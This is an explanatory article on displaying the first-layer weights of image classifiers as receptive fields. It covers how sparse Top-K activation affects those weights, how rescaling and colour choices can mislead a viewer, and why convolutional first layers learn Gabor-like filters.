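# First-layer neuron weights in image classifiers as receptive fields, and the effect of sparse activation

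## What a first-layer neuron computes and what a receptive field is

An image classifier is a program that takes the pixels of a picture and returns a class, such as "frog" or "seven". Most image classifiers are neural networks, which consist of layers of units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by learned numbers, called weights, adds up the products and passes the result on. A first-layer neuron's inputs are the pixels themselves, so it has one weight for each pixel, and its weights can be arranged in the shape of the picture and displayed as an image.

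Researchers have long displayed a first-layer neuron's weights as a picture in the hope that it shows what the neuron responds to. This is still standard practice. In a January lecture at the University of Washington, Farhadi and Pratt (2026) listed filters first among ways to visualise what a model has learned. Depending on the network, the pictures may show strokes, stripes or a blurred animal, or look like noise. *Sparse Distributed Memory is a Continual Learner* (Bricken, Davies and colleagues, 2023) reports much more recognisable pictures from a network in which only a few neurons could be active for any one image than from an ordinary network. Whether sparse activity makes weights readable in general depends on what the neuron computes and on what people mean by its "receptive field", a neuroscience term with two meanings.

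### One neuron and its weights

Write an image as a list of numbers x, one for each pixel and colour channel. The neuron has a weight vector w of the same length and one further number b, its bias. It computes a weighted sum z and passes it through an activation function f:

z = w · x + b = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b

output = f(z)

If pixel i brightens by 0.1, z changes by 0.1 × wᵢ, whatever the rest of the image contains. A positive weight is excitatory (light at that pixel increases z), a negative weight is inhibitory, and a weight near zero means the pixel has little effect. The bias shifts the whole sum up or down, but it doesn't appear in a picture of the weights because it isn't tied to any pixel.

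Most of the examples come from two image datasets, MNIST and CIFAR-10. MNIST contains 60,000 training and 10,000 test images of handwritten digits, white on black. Each image has 28 × 28 grey pixels, so a neuron that takes in a whole image has 784 weights. CIFAR-10 contains small colour photographs in ten classes, including birds, frogs, deer and horses. Each photograph has 32 × 32 pixels in three colour channels, so a neuron that takes in a whole photograph has 3,072 weights.

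CIFAR-10 photographs are far harder for a simple network than MNIST digits. Bricken and colleagues trained networks with one hidden layer (a single layer of neurons between pixels and class scores) on all classes at once. The networks classified 98 to 99% of held-out images correctly on MNIST, but only 53% on raw CIFAR-10 pixels. Weight images from such a CIFAR-10 network therefore come from a mediocre classifier, even if they look striking.

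### Why only the first layer has weights in pixel space

A second-layer neuron also has a weight vector, but its entries multiply the outputs of first-layer neurons, which have no natural arrangement as a picture. If the activation function f were the identity, we could find the neuron's weights on the pixels by multiplying each first-layer weight image by the second-layer weight that connects to it and adding the results. This would work because a weighted sum of weighted sums of pixels is itself a weighted sum of pixels. It fails with a nonlinear f because some first-layer neurons output zero for a given image and drop out of the total, so the effective combination changes from image to image.

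Testolin, Piccolini and Suweis (2018), in *Deep learning systems as complex networks*, nevertheless drew such combined pictures for the second and third layers of a network trained on MNIST without labels, and described the method as indirect. Thibeau-Sutre, Collin and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability of Machine Learning Methods Applied to Neuroimaging*, warn that pictures of hidden-layer weights can mislead for this reason. Colour is also lost, because only the first layer's three input channels stand for red, green and blue. According to *Visualizing Weights*, an essay on vision networks, pictures of first-layer weights are common and those of any other layer are rare.

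A first-layer neuron in a fully connected network covers the whole image, with one weight for every pixel and channel. In a convolutional network, each first-layer neuron covers only a patch of the image, and the network applies the same small block of weights, called a filter or kernel, to one patch after another. AlexNet, a convolutional network trained on the ImageNet photographs, has 96 filters in its first layer, each 11 × 11 pixels in three colour channels, which makes 363 weights per filter. A fully connected neuron on the same 224 × 224 colour images would need 150,528 weights.

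The weight image of a fully connected neuron shows a pattern at a fixed place, so a stroke in its upper left corner refers only to that corner of the input. A filter's picture shows a small pattern, and the network applies the filter at every position, so the output is a map of where the pattern occurs rather than a single number. Bau Lab's course notes, *Neuron Interpretation*, explain that some researchers call the whole map a neuron, while others call it a channel and use "neuron" for one position in it.

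### Activation functions

The activation function converts the sum z into the neuron's output. Older networks often used the sigmoid, 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), which maps any sum to a value between 0 and 1. Testolin and colleagues used this value as the probability that a neuron is on. The hyperbolic tangent, tanh, has a similar S shape but runs from −1 to 1. Neither function gives an output of exactly zero over a whole range of sums.

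The rectified linear unit (ReLU) silences neurons with a negative sum z by setting their output to zero, and it leaves positive sums unchanged. A rectified power also raises the positive part to a power n, giving max(0, z)ⁿ, which is ReLU when n = 1. Higher powers increase the output of strongly driven neurons relative to weakly driven ones. For example, sums of 0.9 and 0.3 differ by a factor of 3 under ReLU and by a factor of 27 when n = 3.

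Each of these functions acts on one neuron at a time and never decreases as z increases. So if one image gives a neuron a larger sum than another image does, it also gives an output at least as large.

Top-K instead makes the neurons of a layer compete, so that only the k most strongly driven neurons stay active for each image. The plain form keeps the k largest values unchanged and sets the rest to zero. *k-Sparse Autoencoders* (Makhzani and Frey, 2013) used this form in autoencoders, which are networks that learn to reproduce their own input. Bricken and colleagues used a variant that also subtracts the (k+1)th largest value from each value it keeps. The table applies both rules to five neurons with k = 2.

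| Neuron | Weighted sum | ReLU | Top-K, survivors unchanged | Top-K, next value subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| D | −0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| E | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |

The subtraction removes a jump in C's output. Suppose C's sum falls towards E's 0.4. Under the plain rule, C's output falls to 0.4 and then drops abruptly to zero when E's sum becomes larger. With the subtraction, C's output decreases smoothly to zero.

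Under either rule, whether a neuron is active depends on the other neurons' sums as well as its own. If E's sum rises to 0.8, C becomes inactive even though its own sum is still 0.7. An image can match a neuron's weights well and still leave it inactive because two other neurons match the image better. So although either rule may make the weight images look clearer, it also makes them harder to interpret.

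Top-K can also create "dead" neurons, which are never among the k most active for any image and so stop learning. A noisy weight image may belong to one of them. Makhzani and Frey started with a large k and lowered it, for example from 100 to 15 over the first half of training, so that every neuron had a chance to learn something before fewer could be active. Top-K has since spread beyond images. For example, *How a Bilingual LM Becomes Bilingual* (2025) applies it in sparse autoencoders that analyze a language model's internal representations.

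### Sparse activity and sparse weights

"Sparse" can describe a network's activity or its connections. Activation sparsity means that few neurons are active for any one input, while weight sparsity means that most of a neuron's weights are zero. In a layer of 10,000 neurons with k = 10, only 0.1% of the neurons are active for each image, but each of those ten may have 3,072 non-zero weights. Bricken and colleagues compared their Top-K networks with a version of NISPA, a method that prunes and regrows connections, in which 80% of the weights were zero.

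Weight sparsity directly changes the picture of a neuron's weights by blanking most of its pixels. Activation sparsity doesn't constrain the weights, so it can affect the picture only through training, because a neuron that is active for fewer images learns from fewer images.

Sparse activity can mean that each image activates few neurons or that each neuron is active for few images. Makhzani and Frey objected to an earlier method that penalised each neuron's average activity over the whole data set, because a low average does not guarantee that each image activates only a few neurons. Top-K does guarantee this, but it does not guarantee that each neuron is seldom active. When Bricken and colleagues stopped normalising weight lengths in their Top-K network, a few neurons with very large weights were active for up to half of all inputs.

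### The two meanings of "receptive field"

The term "receptive field" is older than artificial neural networks. *A computational theory of visual receptive fields* traces it to Charles Sherrington, who used it for the area of the body surface where a stimulus could set off a reflex. In 1938 Haldan Keffer Hartline applied it to vision, defining a receptive field as the area of the retina that must receive light to make a particular nerve cell discharge. A region of this kind is one of the term's two current meanings.

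The other meaning came from attempts to map what lay inside the region. Kuffler (1953), in *Discharge Patterns and Functional Organization of Mammalian Retina*, moved a small spot of light across the retina of a cat while recording from single ganglion cells, whose fibres form the optic nerve. In a typical cell, light at the centre of the field produced impulses while it was on, and light in the surrounding ring produced impulses only when it went off. Other cells had the opposite arrangement. Both arrangements are examples of the centre-surround pattern, in which a spot of one sign lies inside a ring of the other. Kuffler proposed widening the definition to include every area that excited or inhibited the cell, even areas that could not make it discharge by themselves. Lettvin, Maturana and colleagues (1959), in *What the Frog's Eye Tells the Frog's Brain*, used Kuffler's wider definition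 and apologised to Hartline for the "slight change in meaning".

Hubel and Wiesel (1959), in *Receptive Fields of Single Neurones in the Cat's Striate Cortex*, found a different layout further along the visual pathway. They studied 45 cells closely, mapping where light excited or inhibited each one. Many fields had a long, narrow central region with regions on either side where light had the opposite effect. One cell responded strongly to a vertical 1° by 8° slit of light but did not respond to the same slit turned horizontal or to a spot that covered the entire field.

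Hubel and Wiesel explained this by adding the effects of the excitatory and inhibitory areas. The vertical slit lay along the excitatory strip and missed the inhibitory flanks, whereas the horizontal slit and the large spot also covered inhibitory areas. A weighted sum works the same way. If the positive and negative weights add up to zero, a uniformly bright image contributes nothing to z, while a bright bar along the positive strip contributes a great deal. Such a field is usually described mathematically as a Gabor filter, a pattern of parallel light and dark stripes at one orientation that fade with distance from the centre.

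Work on artificial networks has inherited both meanings. For convolutional networks, the term usually means the region, the patch of the input that can affect a neuron. According to lecture slides from the University of Toronto, tracing this patch back layer by layer shows that neurons near the top depend on almost the entire image. For a fully connected first-layer neuron, the region is always the entire image, so only the pattern of excitation and inhibition can distinguish one neuron from another. Testolin and colleagues therefore define the receptive field of a first-layer neuron as the picture of its weights. "Receptive field" has this second meaning here.

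The parallel with biology is close but incomplete. Physiologists cannot read a cell's weights directly, so they must infer its receptive field from its responses, and Kuffler found that the field he mapped changed with the background light. *A computational theory of visual receptive fields* notes that white noise (random, unrelated pixel values) can be used to characterise a visual neuron completely if the neuron is linear. A first-layer neuron is exactly linear up to the sum z, and its weights can be read directly. The activation function and any competition with other neurons come after z and are not linear.

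### What "interpretable" can mean

Bricken and colleagues describe their sparse network's receptive fields as "significantly more interpretable" than those of a ReLU network, where "interpretable" could mean at least three things.

A weight image may be interpretable because a person sees a frog, a stroke or an edge in it. This judgement is about the picture and the viewer, and it can depend on how the weights are converted to shades of grey or colour. It requires no data about the neuron's behaviour.

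A weight image may also let a viewer predict which inputs activate the neuron. Bricken and colleagues took a step towards testing this by looking up the three training images that most strongly activated a neuron with a frog-like weight image, and the images resembled the frog. Testolin and colleagues found some neurons whose weight images were only fuzzy blobs, but a blob may still accurately describe what drives the sum. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) built networks in which feature visualisations, images that a computer optimises to activate a neuron, showed arbitrary patterns unconnected to the network's behaviour on natural images. Their result concerns optimised images and not first-layer weights, which are part of the computation itself, but it shows that a clear picture does not guarantee a correct account of a neuron.

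The most demanding reading of the weight image is that it shows what the neuron contributes to the classification. The image alone cannot show this, even in a network with one hidden layer, because the neuron also has an outgoing weight for each class. Its contribution to the score for "frog" is its output multiplied by the outgoing weight for "frog". A neuron with a frog-like weight image might raise the frog score or mainly lower the deer score, and the image would be the same in both cases. Blank areas also need care, because a model may not use an input that is associated with the class if it can perform well without it, as Thibeau-Sutre and colleagues point out for simple linear models.

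## How a weight vector is turned into a picture

To draw a weight image, a program arranges a neuron's weights in the order of the input pixels and converts each number into a brightness or a colour. Only one order is correct, but there are many valid ways to convert the numbers, and the same weights can look like a bright object on a black background with one conversion and a faint smudge on grey with another.

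### Reshaping the vector

Software usually stores all the first-layer weights in one table, often with a column for each neuron. *Visualization of MLP weights on MNIST*, an example in the manual of the Python library scikit-learn, trains a network with 40 hidden neurons, so its table has 784 rows, one for each pixel, and 40 columns. To draw one neuron, the program takes its column, cuts it into 28 runs of 28 weights and stacks the runs as the rows of a picture, so the 29th weight is at the left end of the second row.

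Reshaping a weight vector into a picture works only if it follows the same pixel order used to flatten the training images. Deep Learning Tutorials' *Miscellaneous*, a page of plotting code, explains that the weight for input j is at position j of the vector, so the reshaping that restores a flattened image also puts each weight at its pixel's location.

Colour makes it easier to arrange the weights incorrectly. SDMLP, Bricken and colleagues' Top-K network, has no biases, and its weight vectors are non-negative and have length one. To draw its neurons, they reshaped each vector of 3,072 weights to 3 × 32 × 32, which gives a full grid of red weights, then one of green and one of blue. Matplotlib, a Python plotting library, expects the colour channels last, as 32 × 32 × 3, so the program has to move the channel axis to the end. If it instead reshapes the original vector directly to 32 × 32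 × 3, the red weights of the first three pixels become the red, green and blue weights of the first pixel, and a clear pattern turns into coloured stripes and fragments. Running a training photograph through the same code makes the error easy to see.

Reshaping also requires the inputs to be pixels. In Bricken and colleagues' main experiments, another network converted each photograph into 256 numbers, which the SDMLP took as input. Those numbers have no positions in the image, so the weight images come from separate networks trained directly on pixels.

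### Why normalised weights look black

A screen needs a brightness for every pixel, usually a number from 0 (black) to 1 (white) or a whole number from 0 to 255. For a grid of single numbers, Matplotlib by default maps the lowest to 0 and the highest to 1. It treats red, green and blue values as finished colours, so it doesn't rescale them. It clips anything outside the range, which turns every negative weight into 0. The same plotting command therefore shows greyscale MNIST weights at full contrast but makes a picture of CIFAR-10 colour weights nearly black.

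L2 normalisation makes the colour picture darker still. It scales the weight vector so that the squares of its entries sum to one:

w₁² + w₂² + … + w₃₀₇₂² = 1

The average squared weight is then 1/3,072, and its square root, the root-mean-square weight, is

1/√3072 ≈ 0.018

A vector of 3,072 weights with a norm of 1 has a root-mean-square weight of 1/√3,072 ≈ 0.018. That is 4.6 levels on the scale from 0 to 255, which looks black on an ordinary screen. Since the SDMLP's weights are non-negative, their average cannot exceed the root-mean-square value, so the average brightness of the picture is also at most 4.6 levels. On MNIST, with 784 weights, the root-mean-square value is 1/√784 = 1/28 ≈ 0.036, or about 9 levels. Individual weights can be much larger if the others are small. If only 1% of the 3,072 weights were non-zero, those 31 or so would have a root-mean-square value of about 0.18,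 or 46 levels, and would be visible as dim dots.

Bricken and colleagues also normalised their CIFAR-10 photographs, and report that these look black for the same reason. The photographs are still intact, because dividing every pixel by the same number preserves the ratios between them. The program loses information only if it rounds the values to whole brightness levels before stretching them. Most of the weights would then fall on a few levels, and the stretched picture would be coarse and blotchy.

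### Min–max rescaling

The usual remedy is to shift and stretch the weights until they fill the available range:

y = (w − min w) / (max w − min w)

The smallest weight becomes 0 and the largest becomes 1. For a neuron with four weights, −0.02, 0, 0.01 and 0.04, the range is 0.06, so the weight of 0.01 becomes (0.01 + 0.02)/0.06 = 0.5. The table shows all four results, then the results when a fifth weight of 0.4 is added.

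| Weight | Brightness, four weights | Brightness with a fifth weight of 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| −0.02 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.05 |
| 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.07 |
| 0.04 | 1 | 0.14 |
| 0.4 | – | 1 |

With four weights, a pixel that has no influence on the neuron appears medium-dark grey. Its shade is −min w/(max w − min w), which depends on the neuron's smallest and largest weights and so can differ between pictures. Adding the fifth weight squeezes the original four into the darkest seventh of the range. A single extreme weight among 3,072 can squeeze all the others in the same way, so that a viewer would see a bright dot on black where there may be a detailed pattern.

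Min–max rescaling gives the same picture if we multiply all the weights by a positive number or add a constant to them. L2 normalisation divides all the weights by one positive number, so it affects training but not the rescaled picture. Adding a constant matters more because it changes what the neuron responds to. For example, the weights (0.01, 0.02, 0.03) and (−0.01, 0, 0.01) both become (0, 0.5, 1), but the first neuron responds to light on any of the three pixels, while the second responds only to a difference in brightness between the two end pixels. If all three pixels have brightness 1, the first neuron's weighted sum is 0.06 and the second's is 0.

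Min–max rescaling always preserves the order of the weights, so a pixel with a larger weight is brighter in the picture than one with a smaller weight. Rescaling can make a recognizable image in the weights, such as a frog, hard to see, but it cannot produce one from weights that contain only noise.

### Subtracting the minimum and multiplying by 1/max

Bricken and colleagues describe their rescaling as subtracting the minimum, x − min(x), and then multiplying by 1/max(x), which they call standard practice. Whether this equals the formula above depends on whether the program finds the maximum before or after subtracting the minimum.

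If the maximum is found after the minimum is subtracted, dividing the shifted weights by it is the same as dividing them by the range, because the largest shifted weight is max w − min w. The code in Deep Learning Tutorials overwrites the weights with their shifted values, then divides by their maximum plus 0.00000001 to avoid dividing by zero when all the weights are equal. The description by Bricken and colleagues matches this code if it is read as a sequence of steps.

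If max(x) instead means the largest original weight, the result is generally different. The four example weights shift to (0, 0.02, 0.03, 0.06), and dividing by 0.04 gives (0, 0.5, 0.75, 1.5). The last value is out of range, so the program would clip it to 1. A weight of zero would appear at 0.5 instead of 0.33.

The choice of reading hardly matters for the SDMLP, whose weights can't be negative. If the smallest weight is exactly zero, the subtraction changes nothing and both readings give the same picture. If it is slightly above zero, the brightest pixel under the second reading is just short of white. The ordinary ReLU network that Bricken and colleagues drew beside the SDMLP can have weights of either sign, so the second reading would turn many of its stronger positive weights pure white.

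### One scale for each neuron or one for all

A figure normally shows many neurons in a grid, and the program can use a separate minimum and maximum for each neuron or one pair for all of them. The Deep Learning Tutorials code stretches each neuron separately by default. PyTorch's *make_grid*, a function that tiles images, doesn't rescale by default. With rescaling on, it uses one minimum and maximum for the whole grid, and another option scales each image separately. scikit-learn's example uses one pair of limits for all 40 neurons, so a given grey represents the same weight in every image.

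Published captions don't always make clear which choice was made. *Emergence of Sparse Representations from Noise* (Bricken, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2023) shows 125 receptive fields from a network trained to remove noise from photographs. The caption's description of the values as rescaled to span 0 to 255 fits either choice.

The choice of scale matters most for weak neurons. Dividing the four example weights by 20 gives −0.001, 0, 0.0005 and 0.002. For any image, the weighted sum of a neuron with these weights (leaving out the bias) is one twentieth of the original neuron's. Stretching each neuron's weights separately makes the two pictures identical. On a common scale from −0.02 to 0.04, the weak neuron's brightnesses all lie between 0.32 and 0.37, so its picture is an almost even grey.

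An untrained neuron's weights are small random numbers, but separate stretching also spreads these from pure black to pure white. The result is speckle with as much contrast as any trained neuron's picture, and a viewer could easily mistake it for a complicated learned pattern. scikit-learn's example mentions that weights may look unstructured because the network never used them, and that longer training would make its own network's pictures much smoother. Unused neurons can be very common. When Bricken and colleagues trained a ReLU network on CIFAR-10 pixels with Adam or RMSProp, two standard training algorithms, up to 95% of the neurons ended up dead, with only minor effects on accuracy. Nine neurons drawn at random from such a network could all be dead, and separate stretching would show them all at full contrast.

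A common scale also has a weakness, because large weights don't always make a neuron important. In a ReLU network, we can multiply a neuron's incoming weights and bias by 10 and divide its outgoing weights by 10 without changing any of the network's outputs. The neuron would look ten times stronger on a common scale without contributing any more. Under Top-K, the same rescaling can change the outputs, because a larger sum helps a neuron rank among the k that stay active. The SDMLP's weight vectors all have the same length, so on a common scale its neurons would differ in contrast only because some concentrate their weight on fewer pixels.

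### Scales that keep zero in one place

To show which weights are excitatory and which are inhibitory, a picture needs a fixed shade for zero. A symmetric scale provides one. Let m be the largest absolute weight, and set

y = ½ (1 + w/m)

Zero always becomes 0.5, positive weights are lighter, and negative weights are darker. The four example weights, with m = 0.04, become (0.25, 0.5, 0.63, 1). The negative weight is no longer pure black, which is correct because it is half as strong as the largest positive weight. Some of the contrast range goes unused when the largest positive and negative weights differ in magnitude.

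In *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*, Olshausen and Field (1996) scaled each learned pattern for display to fill the grey range but kept zero at the same grey in every pattern, with black for negative and white for positive. Their figure shows the sign of every weight but not the relative strength of different patterns.

The script *display_network.m* subtracts the mean of all the weights in the network and then divides each neuron's weights by that neuron's largest absolute value, so mid-grey stands for the mean weight rather than zero. The difference is negligible if the mean is near zero, but not when the weights are non-negative. For example, a neuron with weights 0, 0, 0.01 and 0.04, drawn on its own, has a mean of 0.0125. Its two zero weights appear darker than mid-grey, at a brightness of 0.27, as though light at those pixels inhibited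 the neuron.

The sign of a weight is easier to see in two colours than in shades of grey. A common colour scale runs from blue (negative) through white (zero) to red (positive). Krotov and Hopfield (2017), in *Dense Associative Memory is Robust to Adversarial Inputs*, scaled the weights of their MNIST networks to lie between −1 and 1 and showed them in colour with a colour bar. They kept greyscale for the digits themselves and warned readers not to confuse the two kinds of picture. Matplotlib's default colour scale, viridis, is less suitable because it runs from dark purple to yellow and has no neutral colour for zero.

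Even when a picture shows the sign of each weight correctly, readers need to know the range of the inputs to interpret it. scikit-learn's example divides the MNIST pixels by 255, so the black background is 0 and contributes nothing to the sum, whatever its weights are. Krotov and Hopfield mapped the pixels to a range from −1 to 1, so a black pixel is −1 and a negative weight on it raises the sum. In both cases, a digit's stroke over a blue patch of negative weights lowers the sum, but in Krotov and Hopfield's networks, black background there raises it.

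### Clipping and smoothing

A few extreme weights can ruin a symmetric scale just as they ruin min–max rescaling. The common solution is to set limits inside the full range and give weights beyond them the end colours. scikit-learn's example halves both the overall minimum and the overall maximum. For the five weights in the table, this gives limits of −0.01 and 0.2, which doubles the contrast around zero. The rescaled values of 0.01 and 0.04 rise from 0.07 and 0.14 to 0.10 and 0.24, while zero stays at 0.05 because both limits shrank by the same factor.

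Clipping makes a weight at the limit look the same as one far beyond it. In Matplotlib's example, with limits of −1 and 1, clipping maps −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2 to 0, 0, 0.5, 1 and 1. A strongly clipped weight image has flat black and white areas that resemble solid shapes, even though the weights inside them may vary a lot.

Limits based on percentiles depend less on one or two extreme values. Astronomers often need to display faint objects next to bright stars, and Astropy, a Python library for astronomy, can choose limits this way. Clipping the lowest and highest 1% of a neuron's 3,072 weights affects about 31 weights at each end.

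Enlarging the picture can also change its appearance. To enlarge a 28 × 28 weight image, the software has to fill in extra screen pixels. By default, Matplotlib draws each weight as a plain square when it enlarges an image more than threefold, but it blends neighbouring values for most smaller enlargements. A weight image drawn 70 screen pixels wide is enlarged 2.5 times, so it comes out slightly blurred. The blurring softens speckle and can make noisy weights look more like a natural image.

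### Colour channels together or apart

In a colour weight image, the red, green and blue weights can be stretched together or separately. sklearn-theano's *Visualization of first layer filters*, a code example for a convolutional network called OverFeat, finds a separate minimum and maximum for each channel of each filter. The Deep Learning Tutorials code also handles the channels one at a time.

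Separate stretching discards the balance between the colours. Suppose a neuron has weights of zero everywhere except in a central spot, where its red weight is 0.10 and its green and blue weights are 0.01. Stretched together, the spot becomes (1, 0.1, 0.1), a strong red. Stretched separately, it becomes (1, 1, 1), which is white, so a neuron that responds mainly to red light appears to have no colour preference. Separate stretching can also add false colour. If the green weights are only faint noise, it raises that noise to full strength and scatters green and magenta specks across the picture.

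Joint stretching keeps the differences between the channels in proportion, but the colours of signed weights remain hard to interpret. For example, suppose a neuron's weights run from −0.04 to 0.04, so that zero appears as mid-grey. At one pixel, its red weight is −0.04 and its green and blue weights are zero, so red light there inhibits the neuron and green and blue light have no effect. Min–max rescaling turns this pixel into (0, 0.5, 0.5), a dark cyan, which could be misread as a preference for cyan.

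### Non-negative and signed weights side by side

These effects combine when a figure compares a network that allows only non-negative weights with one that allows both signs, as in the comparison of the SDMLP and the ReLU network. For example, two neurons with weights (0, 0, 0.01, 0.04) and (−0.04, 0, 0.01, 0.04) differ only in the first weight. Min–max rescaling turns these into (0, 0, 0.25, 1) and (0, 0.5, 0.63, 1). As a result, the weight of 0.01 is dark in the first picture and fairly light in the second, and zero is black in the first and mid-grey in the second.

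The non-negative neuron's picture is also easier for people to read. Black means no influence, much as black in a photograph means no light, so the weights look like an ordinary picture of an object. In the signed neuron's picture, black means strong inhibition, which has no equivalent in a photograph. Some of the difference in clarity between two such networks may therefore come from the display. The display can't account for all of it, because min–max rescaling preserves the order of the weights, so a recognisable deer or frog must already be present in them. Judging how much clearer one network's weights are requires showing both networks on the same symmetric scale, where the non-negative weights leave the negative half unused.

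The table compares the main options. Clipping can be added to any of them, at the cost of merging the extremes.

| Scale | Sign of a weight | Shade of zero | Relative strength of neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Min–max, each neuron | Lost | Varies between neurons | Lost |
| Min–max, all neurons | Readable only with a scale bar | Same for all | Kept |
| Symmetric, each neuron | Kept | Same for all | Lost |
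| Symmetric, all neurons | Kept | Same for all | Kept |

### A recommended procedure

1. Send a training image through the reshaping code to check the order of pixels and channels.
2. Record each neuron's smallest and largest weight, the length of its weight vector, and how many images activate it. Label dead neurons or leave them out.
3. Draw the weights on a two-colour scale symmetric about zero, with the same limits for all neurons and a colour bar. If a few weights dominate, clip at a percentile and state which one.
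4. If weak neurons are too faint to see, add a second version with a separate symmetric scale for each neuron, and print its limit m beside it.
5. For colour inputs, show the red, green and blue weights as three panels with the same limits. A combined colour picture can go next to them if one scale covers all three channels.
6. To compare networks whose weights differ in size, divide each weight vector by its length before applying the common scale. Unlike subtracting the minimum, this leaves zero where it is.
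7. Draw some neurons from the same network before training, using identical settings, so that viewers can see what random weights look like.

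## What the first layers of ordinary image classifiers look like

Even a modern convolutional network can have a noisy first layer. In *The Shape of Events*, Kihara, Yasuki and Taki (2026) trained ResNet-34, a widely used 34-layer network, on ImageNet photographs in the usual way. They drew some of its first-layer filters, stretching each one separately, and describe them as noisy, high-frequency patterns. They also trained a copy of the network on the same photographs without labels, to reproduce the outputs of another network that had learned from event-camera recordings. An event camera registers only changes in brightness, so its recordings consist largely of edges. The copy's filters were smooth and included plain colours, opposed colours and Gabor-like stripes.

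Separate stretching can exaggerate noise in weak filters, but Kihara and colleagues applied it to both networks. They also measured how closely neighbouring weights agree and how closely the red, green and blue weights agree. Averaged over all the filters, both measures were substantially higher in the copy. A filter with similar red, green and blue weights should respond to brightness and very little to hue. When Kihara and colleagues rotated the hue of an image, the outputs of many early channels changed in the ordinary network, but very few did in the copy.

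Smoother filters don't indicate a more accurate network. The network with the smoother filters classified 53.5% of ImageNet validation images correctly, compared with 73.9% for the ordinary one. A third version, which learned from both the labels and the event-trained network, reached 69.7%, and its two averages stayed close to the ordinary network's.

### Stripes and colour contrasts

Older descriptions of convolutional networks are more uniform. The 96 first-layer filters of AlexNet (2012) include blobs and oriented edges and bars of various sizes, according to *Gabor Layers Enhance Network Robustness* (2019). Olah, Cammarata and colleagues reported in *An Overview of Early Vision in InceptionV1* (2020) that the first layer of every vision model they had looked at consisted mostly of Gabor filters and colour-contrast detectors, which respond to one colour next to another.

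InceptionV1 is an ImageNet classifier from Google with 64 first-layer filters, each 7 × 7 pixels in three colours. Olah and colleagues classified 28 of these (44%) as Gabor filters, according to *Identifying and interpreting tuning dimensions in deep networks* (Dey, Taylor and colleagues, 2020). Gabor and colour-contrast filters together make up 85% of the layer, according to *Distill*, a Dynamically Typed newsletter item about the study. Colour-contrast filters therefore make up a little over 40%, and about 15% are unclassified.

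Olah and colleagues call InceptionV1's filters "messy" compared with those of other models. They speculate that the training signal reached the early layers only weakly, because the network predates batch normalisation (a method of rescaling activity inside a network) and the Adam training algorithm.

The Gabor filters nearly always come in pairs, with one filter the negative of the other. A simple explanation is that ReLU turns negative sums into zero. If a bright-dark edge gives a filter a sum of 0.6, the reversed edge gives −0.6, so the filter outputs zero. The negated filter gives 0.6 for the reversed edge, so the pair can register both. Some neurons in InceptionV1's second layer use both filters in such pairs and respond to an edge whichever side is dark.

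Olah and colleagues call the families of neurons ad hoc and say they gave some neurons only a few minutes' attention. Dey and colleagues tested the families against the layer's activity. They recorded the layer's outputs for a million ImageNet images and extracted 16 components using independent component analysis, a statistical method that splits mixed signals into separate sources. Among these they identified the frequency, angle and phase of stripes (phase is where the light and dark bands fall), and four colour contrasts, such as orange against blue. This supports the families, though Dey and colleagues knew what they hoped to find and acknowledge the risk of confirmation bias in interpreting the components.

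A filter also needs enough pixels to show a readable pattern. Thibeau-Sutre and colleagues point out that AlexNet's 11 × 11 filters are large enough, but they consider pictures of the weights uninformative for most other networks. Many later convolutional networks have 3 × 3 filters in the first layer, which can show a light-dark boundary or a colour but are too small for a full Gabor pattern.

People can read first-layer filters as patterns of light and colour, but not as parts of objects. Even a clear stripe doesn't correspond to anything with an everyday name. A listing by MIT CSAIL compares the 96 first-layer units of an AlexNet-like network with labelled regions of photographs. It scores each unit by dividing the area where the unit is strongly active and the label applies by the area where either is true. Only 13 units reached the cut-off of 0.04, and the best score was 0.11. Those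 units matched four colours, two textures and "sky". Units whose closest label was "banded", the nearest thing to a stripe, scored just below the cut-off.

### The same frequencies, even with random labels

Chowers and Weiss (2022), in *What do CNNs Learn in the First Layer and Why?*, tested the plausible idea that networks learn stripes because stripes help them recognise objects, and found evidence against it.

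They first needed a way to compare whole layers. They took small patches from the training images and computed their principal components, the patterns along which the patches vary most. For photographs these patterns are roughly waves, from coarse to fine. For each pattern uᵢ, they then measured how strongly the layer's K filters respond to it:

eᵢ² = (1/K) × [(w₁ · uᵢ)² + (w₂ · uᵢ)² + … + (w_K · uᵢ)²]

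The list of values eᵢ is the layer's energy profile. It is nearly flat before training and peaks at intermediate frequencies afterward, so the trained layer is less sensitive to very coarse and very fine patterns. On three image datasets, the profiles of VGG11 networks (a common convolutional design) trained from different random starting weights had correlations of 0.97 to 0.99. The correlations between VGG11 and ResNet profiles were 0.80 to 0.92.

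Chowers and Weiss then trained networks on randomly assigned labels, for which no visual feature can be generally useful. The resulting profiles had correlations of 0.90 to 0.96 with those from the true labels. When they froze the first layer at its random starting weights and trained the rest, the performance of deep networks hardly changed, because later layers learned to compensate. *Gabor Layers Enhance Network Robustness* reports test accuracy close to normal, and sometimes better, for networks whose first layer could contain only Gabor filters. If both random filters and Gabor filters give nearly full accuracy, the need for accuracy can't explain why training produces one kind and not the other.

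The explanation that Chowers and Weiss propose lies in the images and in the course of training. They analysed a convolutional network with one hidden layer and no activation function, and assumed that the labels are uncorrelated with each single wave pattern. Let λᵢ be the typical strength of pattern i in the image patches, η the learning rate and t the number of training steps. Apart from a constant factor and a remainder due to the starting weights, the profile is

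eᵢ ∝ |1 − (1 − ηλᵢ²)ᵗ| / λᵢ

The table gives the result for three patterns with η = 0.5. Coarse patterns are the strongest in photographs, so they have the largest λ.

| Pattern | λ | After 1 step | After 1,000 steps | In the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Intermediate | 0.1 | 0.05 | 9.9 | 10 |
| Fine | 0.01 | 0.005 | 4.9 | 100 |

The layer learns strong patterns first. With unlimited training, it would boost each pattern in inverse proportion to its strength, which is called whitening. Training stops before whitening is complete, so the profile peaks at intermediate frequencies. The formula doesn't use labels, and Chowers and Weiss found that it closely fits the profiles of real VGG and ResNet networks.

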